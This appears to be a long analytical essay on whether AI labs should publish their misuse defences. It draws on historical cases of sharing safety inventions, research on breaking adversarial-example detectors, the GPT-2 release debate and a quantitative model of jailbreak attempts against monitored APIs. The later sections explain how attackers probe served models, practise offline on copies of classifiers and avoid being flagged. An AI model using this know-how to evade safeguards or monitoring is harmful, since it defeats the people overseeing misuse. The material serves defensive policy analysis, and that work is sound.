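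Volvo's three-point seat belt is a favourite example of a company sharing a safety invention. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the common estimate that the belt has saved millions of lives. That estimate is for the belt itself, and the effect of opening the patent must be smaller. The US patent, granted in 1962, would have expired in 1979 anyway, and carmakers could have paid for licences or designed around it before then. Many drivers also left their belts unfastened, and no US state required adults to wear them until New York did in 1984. Opening the patent removed one obstacle, but governments still had to require carmakers to fit belts and people to use them.

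Volvo probably lost few sales by sharing. It built its reputation on safety and became known for the belt even though other manufacturers sold it too. Sharing also didn't make the belt less effective, because a belt holds a driver in place equally well however many carmakers know its design.

### The carmakers' agreement on emission controls

US carmakers also agreed to share patents on equipment that reduced air pollution, and the government sued them for it. Their agreement of July 1955 gave each company royalty-free use of the others' patents on emission controls. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of conspiring to delay the equipment. Pop History Dig's *History of Smog* notes that the alleged conspiracy had lasted sixteen years.

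TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported the main allegations at the time. General Motors had developed a simple device that fed unburned fuel from the crankcase back into the engine and cost buyers $5 to $10. All the carmakers could use it free, and they fitted it from the 1963 models onwards. The government said they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed to wait. It also said executives had falsely claimed that fitting new exhaust controls to all 1966 models was technologically impossible, and had changed course only because outside companies had developed similar devices. It accused the carmakers of using the agreement to hold down what they paid outsiders for patents.

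The incentives make the accusation plausible. A driver who buys a cleaner car pays for the equipment but gets almost none of the benefit, since everyone in the city breathes the same air. A carmaker that fits the equipment first has higher costs than its rivals and little to advertise. It also risks showing regulators that the equipment is practical. If the companies all have the same devices and agree when to introduce them, none has to worry that a competitor will move first. The aircraft pool had similar terms for sharing patents, but its members still had a reason to compete because airlines would pay more for a better aeroplane.

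The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government claimed to want. The federal court in Los Angeles approved a settlement in October 1969, and its opinion, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), records that a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. The companies refused any settlement that included an admission of liability. Fifteen states then asked the Supreme Court to order an accelerated research programme, in *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970). In the private lawsuits that followed, the plaintiffs conceded that they did not need to prove any specific delay, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. No trial settled the matter, so the well-known claim that sharing slowed adoption remains an allegation.

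The settlement itself barred the companies from exchanging confidential information about emission controls, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's (1982) summary in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association*. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) later loosened these terms and dropped that ban. It prohibited agreements to delay installation but allowed joint research, and it required the companies to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement with each other to share future patents or restrict publicity about research. They also had to license the old shared patents to anyone without royalties. Under rules like these, companies can give each other a safety technology as long as each decides for itself when to use it, a distinction that also matters to AI labs.

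### Sharing threats without publishing them

In May 1998 the Clinton administration asked the industries that run critical services, such as banking and electricity, to set up information sharing and analysis centres. Financial companies opened one in 1999, and other industries followed. These centres mostly exchange information about attacks. This information loses much of its value if attackers learn that defenders have it.

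Suppose a bank finds that criminals have sent its staff a malicious file from a particular server. The bank reports the server's address and a digital fingerprint of the file to the centre, which can remove the bank's name and warn the other members so that they can block the file before anyone opens it. If the bank published the warning on its website, the criminals could read it, switch servers and alter the file slightly. Many centres therefore label each warning with a colour that shows how widely members may share it. Red restricts the warning to the people who received it, and the most open label allows publication.

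Banks compete for customers, but a bank gains little when criminals rob a competitor, because the criminals may use the same trick on it next. It therefore loses little business by sharing a warning through an information-sharing centre. But the bank may worry that the warning will reveal its own failure to customers or regulators. It can also read other members' warnings without contributing any, and if enough members do this, the centre will have few warnings to pass on. Each new member makes the centre more useful but also adds another place from which a warning can leak.

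Companies also worried that talking to competitors about security might break antitrust law. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information differs greatly from prices or business plans. Congress added a specific exemption in 2015. AI companies now have a comparable body, the Frontier Model Forum.

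A threat-sharing centre suits some AI defences better than others. A lab that discovers a new jailbreak can describe it to other labs in confidence, and each can add examples to its classifier's training data. Such a warning is short-lived and easy to replace. A method such as Heron's lasts longer and is harder to replace, so a leak would matter for longer, and labs might be less willing to rely on a large group to keep it secret.

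### Why makers of self-driving cars keep crash data

Companies that develop autonomous vehicles rarely share detailed records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what the law requires. Official reports often leave out the vehicle's movements and other details an engineer would need to find the cause. To find out why companies share so little, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people who worked with such data, each from a different organisation, by video for 50 to 90 minutes in 2023. Half worked for conventional vehicle manufacturers or suppliers, and half for organisations that specialise in automated driving, including one university. Two of the researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped them into themes.

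All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing. One complained about how many test cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data repeatedly. The interviewees did not think the usual objections, privacy and file size, were decisive. Companies already blur faces and have ways to handle large files. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may partly be an excuse for not sharing.

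The interviewees were more worried about what competitors could learn from the data. A company has to decide which events count as dangerous, and its choices show how it thinks about safety. One interviewee's team, for example, searched its recordings for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist hit by a car often ends up there. The data could also reveal the design of sensors and software, including unreleased prototypes, and show where the company's vehicles tended to fail. Some interviewees also mentioned legal liability.

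Good data was also expensive. One company employed 600 to 700 people to label its recordings. "The data is the new gold," another interviewee said, because the company that finds a solution first can reach the market first. Most interviewees believed their employer was ahead in some part of this work but accepted that no company was ahead in everything. None reported using crash data from outside their company to design vehicles.

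The study is small, and the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks. They note that this may have favoured people more willing than most to discuss confidential practices, and that the interviews give a Western view. The answers are also employees' own accounts, and the people who decide what a company publishes might have answered differently. Still, the interviewees had little reason to exaggerate commercial motives, since blaming privacy would have sounded better.

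Some interviewees suggested ways for companies to learn from each other's data without handing it over. In federated learning, companies take turns training a shared model on their private records, and only the trained model leaves each company. Sandhaus and colleagues also propose that companies contribute dangerous situations to a common simulator. Each company could then test its software on a simulated cyclist who swerves into the road, for example, without revealing how the software responds. AI labs could similarly share a set of jailbreak tests, though they would have to keep it away from attackers.

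### A crash does not study the seat belt

Sharing was easiest when it lost the owner few sales. AT&T earned its money from telephone calls and Volvo kept its reputation for safety, whereas the autonomous-vehicle companies believed that their crash data gave them an advantage over rivals. AI defences vary in how much a lab would lose by sharing them. A safeguard against misuse mainly protects strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack, and may be only a nuisance to a paying customer, so it is more like an emission control than a seat belt. A lab might therefore lose little by sharing a basic filter, and might even want its rivals' products to have the same nuisance. It would lose more by sharing a filter that is unusually cheap or that blocks unusually few harmless requests, because customers would notice the difference.

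The seat-belt analogy fails when a defence has an intelligent opponent. Volvo could share Bohlin's design without making it less effective, but people who want to misuse a model can adapt to a filter they have read about, so the filter may stop fewer attacks after publication. A lab therefore cannot use the number of lives saved by an open seat-belt patent to decide whether to publish a jailbreak classifier. Some AI defences are more like seat belts. If a lab publishes evidence that checking customers' identities reduces abuse, other labs can copy the practice, and the publication hardly helps an attacker without a convincing identity.

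Rivals' safeguards also matter more when the opponent is intelligent, because an attacker blocked by one lab can try another lab's model. If a lab keeps a good defence to itself, it may protect its own model while much of the harm moves elsewhere. Carmakers had no comparable problem, since a seat belt in a Volvo did not make a crash in a Ford more likely.

The autonomous-vehicle companies kept their safety data secret even though, in most of these cases, they had no attackers to fear. A lab's silence about a defence is therefore weak evidence that publishing it would be dangerous. If the lab is worried only about attackers, it can offer the method to rivals under a confidentiality agreement, much as banks exchange warnings. A lab that refuses may have commercial reasons, but it could also have some reason to fear that a rival would leak the method.

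## 2013 to 2023: open machine-learning research and the first arguments for holding some back

AI companies in the 2010s shared far more than the carmakers had, without any agreement to do so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the source code. The companies also gave away software that students and competitors could use to build their own models.

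Companies had commercial reasons to publish their research. Able young researchers wanted to publish because papers showed future employers what they could do, so a secretive company would have found it harder to hire them. A company also lost little by publishing an idea, because rivals needed time to copy it and the company could profit in the meantime.

### Defences that nobody depended on

Researchers who worked on defences followed the same custom. In 2013 two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, showed that an attacker could make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. If f(x) is the label that the network gives to an image x, and y is the correct label, an adversarial example x′ satisfies

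‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where ‖x′ − x‖ measures how much the attacker has changed the image and ε is the most that the rules of the test allow. In one common version of the test, no pixel may change by more than 8 of its 256 levels of brightness.

Dozens of teams proposed defences, and outsiders tried to break them. The tests usually used a set of 70,000 handwritten digits or a set of 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. If a defence failed, a network misclassified a picture and the designers had to withdraw a claim, but the public came to almost no harm.

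People depended on some learned defences, such as spam filters and antivirus programs, and some of their designers published their work anyway. In *Why we release our security research*, a 2019 post now on Elastic's website, researchers at the security company Endgame discussed EMBER, a malware detector they had released with its data. They accepted that the release could help an attacker, but thought it more important that other defenders could study the detector's weaknesses.

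### What strangers found

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, then both at Berkeley, tested ten methods of detecting altered images that other researchers had proposed over the previous year. They considered three kinds of attacker. The first did not know there was a detector. The second knew what kind of detector it was and how it had been trained, but did not have the trained detector or its exact training data. The third had full knowledge of the detector.

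Six of the ten methods worked much less well than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them, and none withstood an attacker who knew everything about them. One detector caught 98.5 per cent of altered images of digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When the attacker knew about it, every attack succeeded, with changes to the images only about 10 per cent larger than without the detector.

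The attacker with partial knowledge resembles someone who has read a lab's paper but cannot see its operating details. This attacker practised on a home-made copy of the defence and still beat the most effective of the ten methods 90 per cent of the time on handwritten digits. Hiding the weights of a published defence therefore achieved little in this test. However, the copy was unusually good because Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker training data similar in size and quality to the designers' own. An outsider would struggle to find such data for a commercial classifier.

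Withholding code did not protect the defences either. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten methods, even by asking for it, so they rebuilt those defences from the published descriptions and broke them.

The following winter Carlini and Wagner joined Anish Athalye of MIT to test nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. All nine were supposed to be secure against white-box attackers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reported that six failed completely and one partly. The three researchers posted this result before the conference met.

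The seven defences shared a flaw, in that they disrupted the calculation a white-box attacker uses to choose what to change, some of them by accident. The networks still made mistakes, but the usual attacks could not find them, so the designers concluded that the mistakes had stopped. The designers of one defence had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible, and reported that their network still got 32.8 per cent of images right. Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind and reduced the figure to zero.

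The other two defences performed as their designers had claimed. Both were forms of adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images until it classifies them correctly. An attacker could still fool the better one about half the time, but the tests had shown other researchers which approach was worth building on.

Designers responded by testing their work harder. In 2017 almost none tried an adaptive attack on their own defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover a wide range of ideas, and found that all were much weaker than claimed. Many designers had reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the designers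 had tried.

The 22 defences in the two later studies had all passed peer review, and there is no sign that their designers tested them in bad faith, but the designers' own tests still misled them. Athalye and colleagues point out that a designer must show that no attack works, while an outsider needs to find only one that does. A designer also has less reason to keep looking once the first few attacks have failed. Bostrom thought developers could fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get less objective feedback on safety.

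These studies are the strongest early evidence for publishing defences. A company that had secretly installed the detector that scored 98.5 per cent might have trusted it until a real attacker got past it. Some of the benefit came from outside testing rather than publication, since the company could have hired Carlini to test the detector in confidence. But it would have had to suspect a problem first, and other designers would not have learned from its mistake.

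Attackers could also learn from the same papers. Tramèr and colleagues wrote theirs as a tutorial that follows each attack from the first reading of the designers' paper to the final success, and they released the code. They noted that the techniques already in the literature had been sufficient. By 2020, then, anybody could look up enough about attacks to beat every new defence in the paper's sample.

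This probably did little harm at the time. The Endgame researchers judged that criminals had much easier and cheaper ways to get past security software than attacking its machine learning. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy beat all thirteen defences, so a reader still needed the skill to adapt an attack to each one. But criminals would have more reason to learn these techniques once a defence kept them from something valuable, and they would need less skill once software could adapt the attacks for them.

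### Which kinds of openness help

Before these tests were finished, some people had begun to question the custom of publishing everything, mostly because they worried about what powerful AI might do. OpenAI had started in December 2015 with openness in its name. Co-founder Elon Musk argued that the best protection against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI, so that no small group could dominate the rest. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement about this both within and outside the AI safety community.

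Bostrom distinguished several kinds of openness, which he thought had different effects. A developer can be open about its science and source code, its safety techniques, its systems' capabilities, or its goals and plans.

He was most worried about openness in science and code, because it would bring competitors closer together. Suppose a developer has built a very powerful system and needs another six months to make it controllable. If it is two years ahead of its rivals, it can take that time. If everyone has the same algorithms, a less careful rival may overtake it. Similarly, only a developer with a comfortable lead can accept a safety measure that makes its system slower.

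Bostrom wrote that openness about safety techniques, by contrast, "seems unambiguously good" as long as it does not reveal too much else. Outsiders who work on safety may be less biased than a developer's own staff. They may also be more willing to help with safety than with performance, because safety benefits everyone, while the profits from performance go mostly to the developer.

His reasoning fits some AI defences better than others. He was thinking of developers racing to build an advanced AI system and of techniques for keeping such a system under control. Those techniques would not obviously work less well after a competitor read about them, but a filter against malicious users might if those users read about it.

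In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, OpenAI, Endgame and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report on deliberate misuse of AI. It recommended that AI researchers adopt practices from fields with more experience of misuse, such as computer security, where those practices applied. It also suggested assessing the risks of some research before publishing it, and sharing some results only in ways that favour safety and security. Another suggestion was central access licensing, in which customers use a system that stays with its provider.

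OpenAI's Charter, published that April, similarly states that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards will become more important. It gives no guidance for cases where security concerns conflict with sharing safety research. A paper about Heron, the invented classifier, would be safety research that other labs could use, but it would also raise a security concern.

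### GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on this in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release a technical paper and a much smaller model, but not the largest version, its training data or its training code. It feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway.

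Many academics were annoyed. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, wrote the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that language researchers had reacted largely negatively. He reported complaints that included the model being nothing special and OpenAI being after publicity. In tweets that Packt Hub collected, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science, and Mark Riedl remarked that withholding the model made it look more impressive while preventing anyone from checking. OpenAI also had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, argued that researchers had to consider, before releasing a model, how people might misuse it.

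Other critics borrowed their arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, and released it so that others could prepare defences. The team argued that malicious people could easily build their own and that obscurity would not protect anyone. Two master's students at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2 to show how easy it was to make one. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, thought OpenAI's delay was too long, since people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them.

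Security researchers were less united. The Endgame team saw a legitimate case for open release, because it lets outsiders check whether a model is as good as its makers say. But they also pointed out that the danger from GPT-2 could not be patched like a software flaw, because it came from people believing what they read, and there will always be newcomers to the internet who have not learned to be suspicious. They thought governments could reproduce the model, but that this was no reason to give it to every amateur. They proposed that researchers with a dangerous model submit it to reviewers, who would check the science and publish a report that included ways to reduce the harm.

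OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while four universities and institutes studied the risks under agreements with the company. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported that OpenAI had monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse but almost no action, and that the people discussing it seemed to lack the skills. They acknowledged that this was weak evidence about the most capable attackers, since governments and organised criminals do not plan on public forums. They also wrote that obscurity was no longer a workable strategy, because anyone motivated enough could reproduce the model from what OpenAI had already published.

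In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the original concern "a misplaced worry", though one that had led the company to its policy of releasing systems gradually and learning from each release. The episode gives a rough idea of how long weights stay exclusive after a company publishes its method, since two students needed about six months to replicate the model.

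OpenAI also had to decide whether to publish a defence. Alongside the full GPT-2 model, it released a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the model's text. OpenAI acknowledged that people could use the detector to practise evading detection, but released it to help researchers working on better detectors.

### Shevlane and Dafoe: who can act on what they read?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, at Oxford, thought that both sides of the GPT-2 argument had relied too much on computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), they set out to compare how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent it.

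They first consider what attackers gain from a publication. Attackers gain little from information that they would have found anyway, alone or from other attackers. A publication also gives little to an attacker who never reads it, cannot understand it, or lacks the other things needed to use it. Publication therefore helps most in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", among attackers skilled enough to use the research but not to have done it themselves.

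Suppose 1,000 people want malicious software from the model that Heron protects, and the lab publishes Heron's method. Perhaps 900 of them would not read the paper or could not use it, and another 20 could have worked out the design by probing the model. Publication helps the remaining 80. If the lab also releases code that anyone can run, many of the 900 may benefit. If it releases the weights, people who could not afford to train a copy may benefit too.

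Shevlane and Dafoe think each researcher deciding whether to publish a paper should ask what decision would be best if the whole field adopted it. They reject researchers' common excuse that holding back a paper is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing, since every group will publish if they all reason that way.

They then turn to the defenders, who may also have known the information already or be unable to use it. For defenders, it also matters how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

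The answers to these questions usually favour publishing software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers may well find the flaw even if nobody publishes it. The case for publishing flaws in locks is much weaker. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only simple remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because a design for a uranium centrifuge helps people make a bomb but doesn't help them build a better shelter.

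Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be more like the locks. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone and trick a company into sending them money. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can patch. A program that detects artificial voices might help, but it would have to monitor people's calls and would sometimes flag a real voice as artificial.

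They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of labs, which might still justify publishing.

Most of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples are research that attackers could use directly, such as text generators. But they also noted that an attacker can use knowledge of a defence, such as the design of a detection system, to improve an attack. Grover's designers had tested something similar by filtering Grover's articles through their detector and keeping only those it missed. The detector had more trouble with these articles until they retrained it on many like them. Shevlane and Dafoe took this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. OpenAI had just released its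 own.

The answers to their questions are mixed for a defence such as Heron. The lab can install a fix easily because it runs Heron on its own servers, but it may not have a complete one. If an outsider reports an attack, the lab can add it to the training data and stop that attack and some similar ones, but others will still work. Publication is more useful if outsiders can suggest a better design than if they can only report more attacks.

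### GPT-4 and the argument over alignment research

By 2023 OpenAI was publishing much less about how it built its models. Its technical report on GPT-4, released that March, gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method. The report cited both competition and safety as reasons, but did not indicate how much each had counted. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important as models improved.

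OpenAI was much more forthcoming about GPT-4's defences. In the report, the company said that more than 50 outside experts had looked for dangerous behaviour, and that it had used GPT-4 itself as a classifier during training to reward the model for refusing the right requests. It also said that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content. So far the company was holding back capabilities research and sharing safety research, roughly as its Charter had predicted.

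Some people in the AI safety community doubted that anyone could separate the two. Their concern was alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. One of its successes was training models on human feedback, a method researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. The method made models more obedient, but it also helped turn them into popular products such as ChatGPT, which drew more money into building stronger models. In January 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led much of the early work on the method, answered critics who thought it had done more harm than good, and stood by his decision to pursue it.

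There was a similar argument about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Understanding a model better may help researchers detect when it is about to do something harmful, for example with an activation probe, but it may also help them build a more capable one. In April of that year, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed deciding case by case what to publish. Researchers would publish work that was unlikely to make models more capable, and would first show riskier work to a few people they trusted.

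Others wanted to go much further, and by 2024 some were arguing that alignment researchers should share almost nothing in public. They argued that the people trying to build powerful AI far outnumbered those trying to make it safe and had far more money, so the builders would make more use of nearly any insight. Even if a single paper had only a small effect, they thought, many small effects would add up.

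Several alignment researchers replied that this overestimated the value of ideas. Thousands of papers propose ways to improve AI, most of the proposals do not work, and the large labs ignore nearly all of them until somebody produces strong evidence. A safety researcher is therefore unlikely to speed up a large lab by accident. Secrecy, however, would certainly damage a small field whose members needed to correct one another's mistakes. It would also require somebody to decide which researchers could be trusted, and the critics doubted that anyone could do this without favouring their own side.

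## 2020 to 2024: what changed when models moved behind APIs

In June 2020, while researchers argued about what to publish, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing the model. Seven months earlier, it had released the full version of GPT-2, which was much smaller. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the API would bring in money, most small companies could not run such large models themselves, and an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI could start with a few approved customers, admit more later, and cut off anyone who caused harm.

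### What serving a model gives the defender

A company makes its model harder to attack by keeping the weights on its own servers. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on security tests done with full access to machine-learning systems that had millions of users. It explains that a black-box attacker generally needs many more attempts than a white-box one. The company can log every attempt.

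A company can also learn from its logs how people misuse its model, which may not be what it expected. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that over two years the company detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Its staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation, and had limited the length of the model's answers to make long misleading articles harder to write. But they also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. A pilot study then showed that the length limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI would probably have learned much less about this misuse if it had released the weights.

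A company can also limit how many requests an account sends, or lock the account. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all the model's parameters, so they suggested that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. A lockout works only on a system the company controls, since someone with a private copy can restart it.

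A company that serves its model through an API can change a defence for every user at once, without waiting for customers to install anything. Changing the main model is harder. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues studied, other software depended on the model's outputs following a certain pattern, so engineers sometimes had to keep old versions running beside new ones, and known flaws could remain for a long time. It worked better to leave the model alone and guard it with separate defences that engineers could patch quickly. The labs' input and output classifiers follow the same design.

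### What it gives the attacker

Serving a model also lets strangers experiment on it. In 2020 OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it could go live. By March 2022 the company had ended its waiting list, and anyone in a supported country could get access quickly. A banned attacker can usually open another account, so a ban adds little more than the expense and effort of signing up again.

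Attackers also get a reply to every attempt. A refusal in the model's own words looks different from an answer that stops halfway, so an attacker may be able to tell which layer intervened. Evtimov and colleagues saw a related problem in systems made of several models. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it behaved unpredictably, which revealed information about the system and helped attackers find inputs that worked.

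Successful attackers can tell others how they did it. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of Swire's model of disclosure, compared them to video-game players who post instructions online for getting past each level. Once one player has found the way around a barrier, others don't have to find it themselves. A jailbreak is often just text, which is even easier to pass on.

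The same jailbreak may work for everyone, because millions of people use the same model behind the same filters. Swire noticed this problem with packaged software, where a hacker who had broken one copy of Microsoft Outlook might know how to break them all. He suggested that manufacturers ship five, fifty or even five million slightly different versions. A lab could similarly vary its classifier between accounts, so that an attack found on one account would sometimes fail on another. But the lab would have to test every version, and customers would complain that the same harmless request worked for a colleague and not for them.

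Network security experts told Swire that news of an attack often spread surprisingly slowly among attackers. Many attackers followed someone else's script and could not work out why a step had failed. A small change to a filter might therefore stop most people who copied a jailbreak, at least until its inventor fixed the jailbreak.

### When the user has the weights

Several arrangements fall between a served model and a fully open one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples from across this range. Developers could send requests to Anthropic's Claude 4 through an API. OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-5 (train it further for their own purposes) but kept the weights. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1 and run it on their own computer.

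*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model's host can monitor use, limit requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and withdraw the model, but can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. Whoever has the copy can train it to stop refusing requests, run it without any separate filter, connect it to other software and pass the result on, and the model's developer may never find out. If the developer later releases a safer version, attackers can keep using the old one.

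Developers also have to decide whether to release a model's weights before they know everything the model can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that people may find ways to make a model much more capable than it appeared in safety tests. If this happens, a company that serves its model through an API can add safeguards. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) says that releasing weights is irreversible, while the developer of a closed model can "in theory" restrict or block access. The qualification is fair because a company that never checks its logs won't know whom to block.

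Open weights let people run a model without sending private data to a company, adapt it to a neglected language, or audit it independently. Researchers can also study how its safeguards work without asking permission.

Hiding a safeguard that is built into a downloadable model achieves little, because attackers have the model and can take as long as they like to remove the safeguard. The argument about secrecy therefore mainly concerns models served through an API. But open models limit how much a served model's defences can achieve. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months. Someone who cannot get past a lab's filter in January may find a model with similar abilities, and no working filter, by the summer. The filter would then have only delayed the attacker, which could still be valuable if people use the time to repair the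 software that the model would have helped to attack.

### Swire's variables for a served model

When Swire published his model in 2004, software that attackers could reach only through a network was a side issue. He argued on a mailing list that attackers cannot always try repeatedly, for instance when a program "is running on someone else's system". Aitel replied that people looking for flaws nearly always control the program completely, and that web applications were one of very few exceptions. AI models served through APIs are now another exception.

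Swire's five variables do not all favour the same policy for such a model.

| Variable | Served model | Downloaded model | For a served model, this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the hidden defence works against a first attack | Often well | Badly, since little is hidden | Secrecy |
| Number of attacks | Very many, though the company can slow each account | As many as the attacker likes | Openness |
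| What an attacker learns from each attack | Something from a block, little from silent monitoring | Potentially everything about the copy | Openness for blocks, secrecy for monitoring |
| Whether attackers share what they learn | Often, and quickly | Often, and quickly | Openness |
| Whether the defender can change the defence before the next attack | Yes, sometimes within a day | Not on copies already downloaded | Secrecy |

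The first row supports secrecy less than it seems to. In the tests by Evtimov and colleagues, attackers usually failed the first time even when they knew everything about the system, so secrecy cannot have been what stopped them. A lab should credit secrecy only with stopping the additional attacks that fail because the attacker does not know how the defence works.

Attackers learn more from some defences than from others. In his early draft, Swire compared a hidden pit with a hidden camera. Intruders who see a companion fall into the pit will walk around it next time, but they can pass a camera repeatedly without noticing it. A classifier that cuts off an answer is like the pit, and a later review of stored conversations is like the camera. If a lab bans an account a week after the offending conversation, the attacker may not know which of several hundred messages caused the ban. Swire thought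 openness might be the best policy for firewalls but would not by itself make surveillance more effective. His reasoning suggests that a lab has better grounds for hiding how it monitors accounts than how its output classifier works.

It is hard to estimate how much attackers learn, as a writer on the Shostack + Friends Blog objected at the time. Swire agreed that this was often so. A defender who guesses too low may rely on a secret for weeks after attackers have worked it out.

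The ability to change a defence between attacks is the most important difference from packaged software. Swire pointed out that if defenders move their pit traps at random, every attack is like a first attack. This works only if the changes make the attackers' knowledge obsolete. If the lab that runs Heron, an invented classifier, lowers the classifier's threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, anyone who has read about the method still knows how it works.

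Swire (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, argued that openness was far more likely to be right for networked computers than for forts, because computers face more attacks and their attackers communicate more. Both conditions hold for a model served through an API, but one of the usual benefits of disclosure is smaller. According to the Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of his article, disclosure helps defenders more when many outsiders use the system and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or make them all adopt a better defence. A lab can protect its own customers without telling them anything, though it can't protect other labs' customers this way.

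### How often an attacker gets caught

Since Swire gave no numbers, his model cannot show how much these considerations matter when they conflict. An invented example can, at least roughly. Suppose an attacker sends one attempted jailbreak after another to a served model. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the lab's monitoring flags each failure with probability d. The attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before succeeding, so the expected number of flags before the first success is

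d(1 − p)/p.

With d = 0.05 and p = 0.001, the attacker fails 999 times on average and is flagged about 50 times. If knowing the defence raises p to 0.01, this falls to 99 failures and about 5 flags. If the lab closes each account at its first flag, the attacker would lose about 50 accounts without that knowledge and 5 with it, which at $20 per account would cost $1,000 and $100. Neither sum would deter a well-funded criminal, but an attacker who doesn't know the defence also gives the lab ten times as many chances to see what they are doing.

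Publication makes less difference if attackers can learn the same thing by probing. If an attacker who has read nothing works out how the defence operates after 500 failures, and p then rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the expected number of flags is about 23. Reading a paper would still reduce this to 5, but the attacker would avoid only 18 flags, compared with 45 if probing taught them nothing.

Offline practice makes much more difference. If the lab publishes a classifier's weights, or enough for someone to build a good imitation, attackers can make their mistakes at home, where nobody flags them. They then send the lab only the attacks that beat the copy. Suppose one in five of these also works on the real system, which is at the low end of the range Carlini gave for attacks carried over from open models to closed ones. The expected number of flags is

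0.05 × 0.8/0.2 = 0.2.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failed attempt is flagged with probability d, an attacker's chance of succeeding before the first flag is p/(p + d(1 − p)). This is five in six for an attacker who has practised offline and about one in 51 for one who starts with no knowledge.

Now suppose the lab changes the defence every week, so much that old jailbreaks fail and what attackers learned before no longer helps. An attacker who can make only 400 attempts a week never reaches the 500 failures needed to understand the defence, so the expected number of flags rises from 23 back to 50. A faster attacker can still learn the defence, but has to start again every week. Finding a new jailbreak each week for a year, that attacker would collect nearly 1,200 flags.

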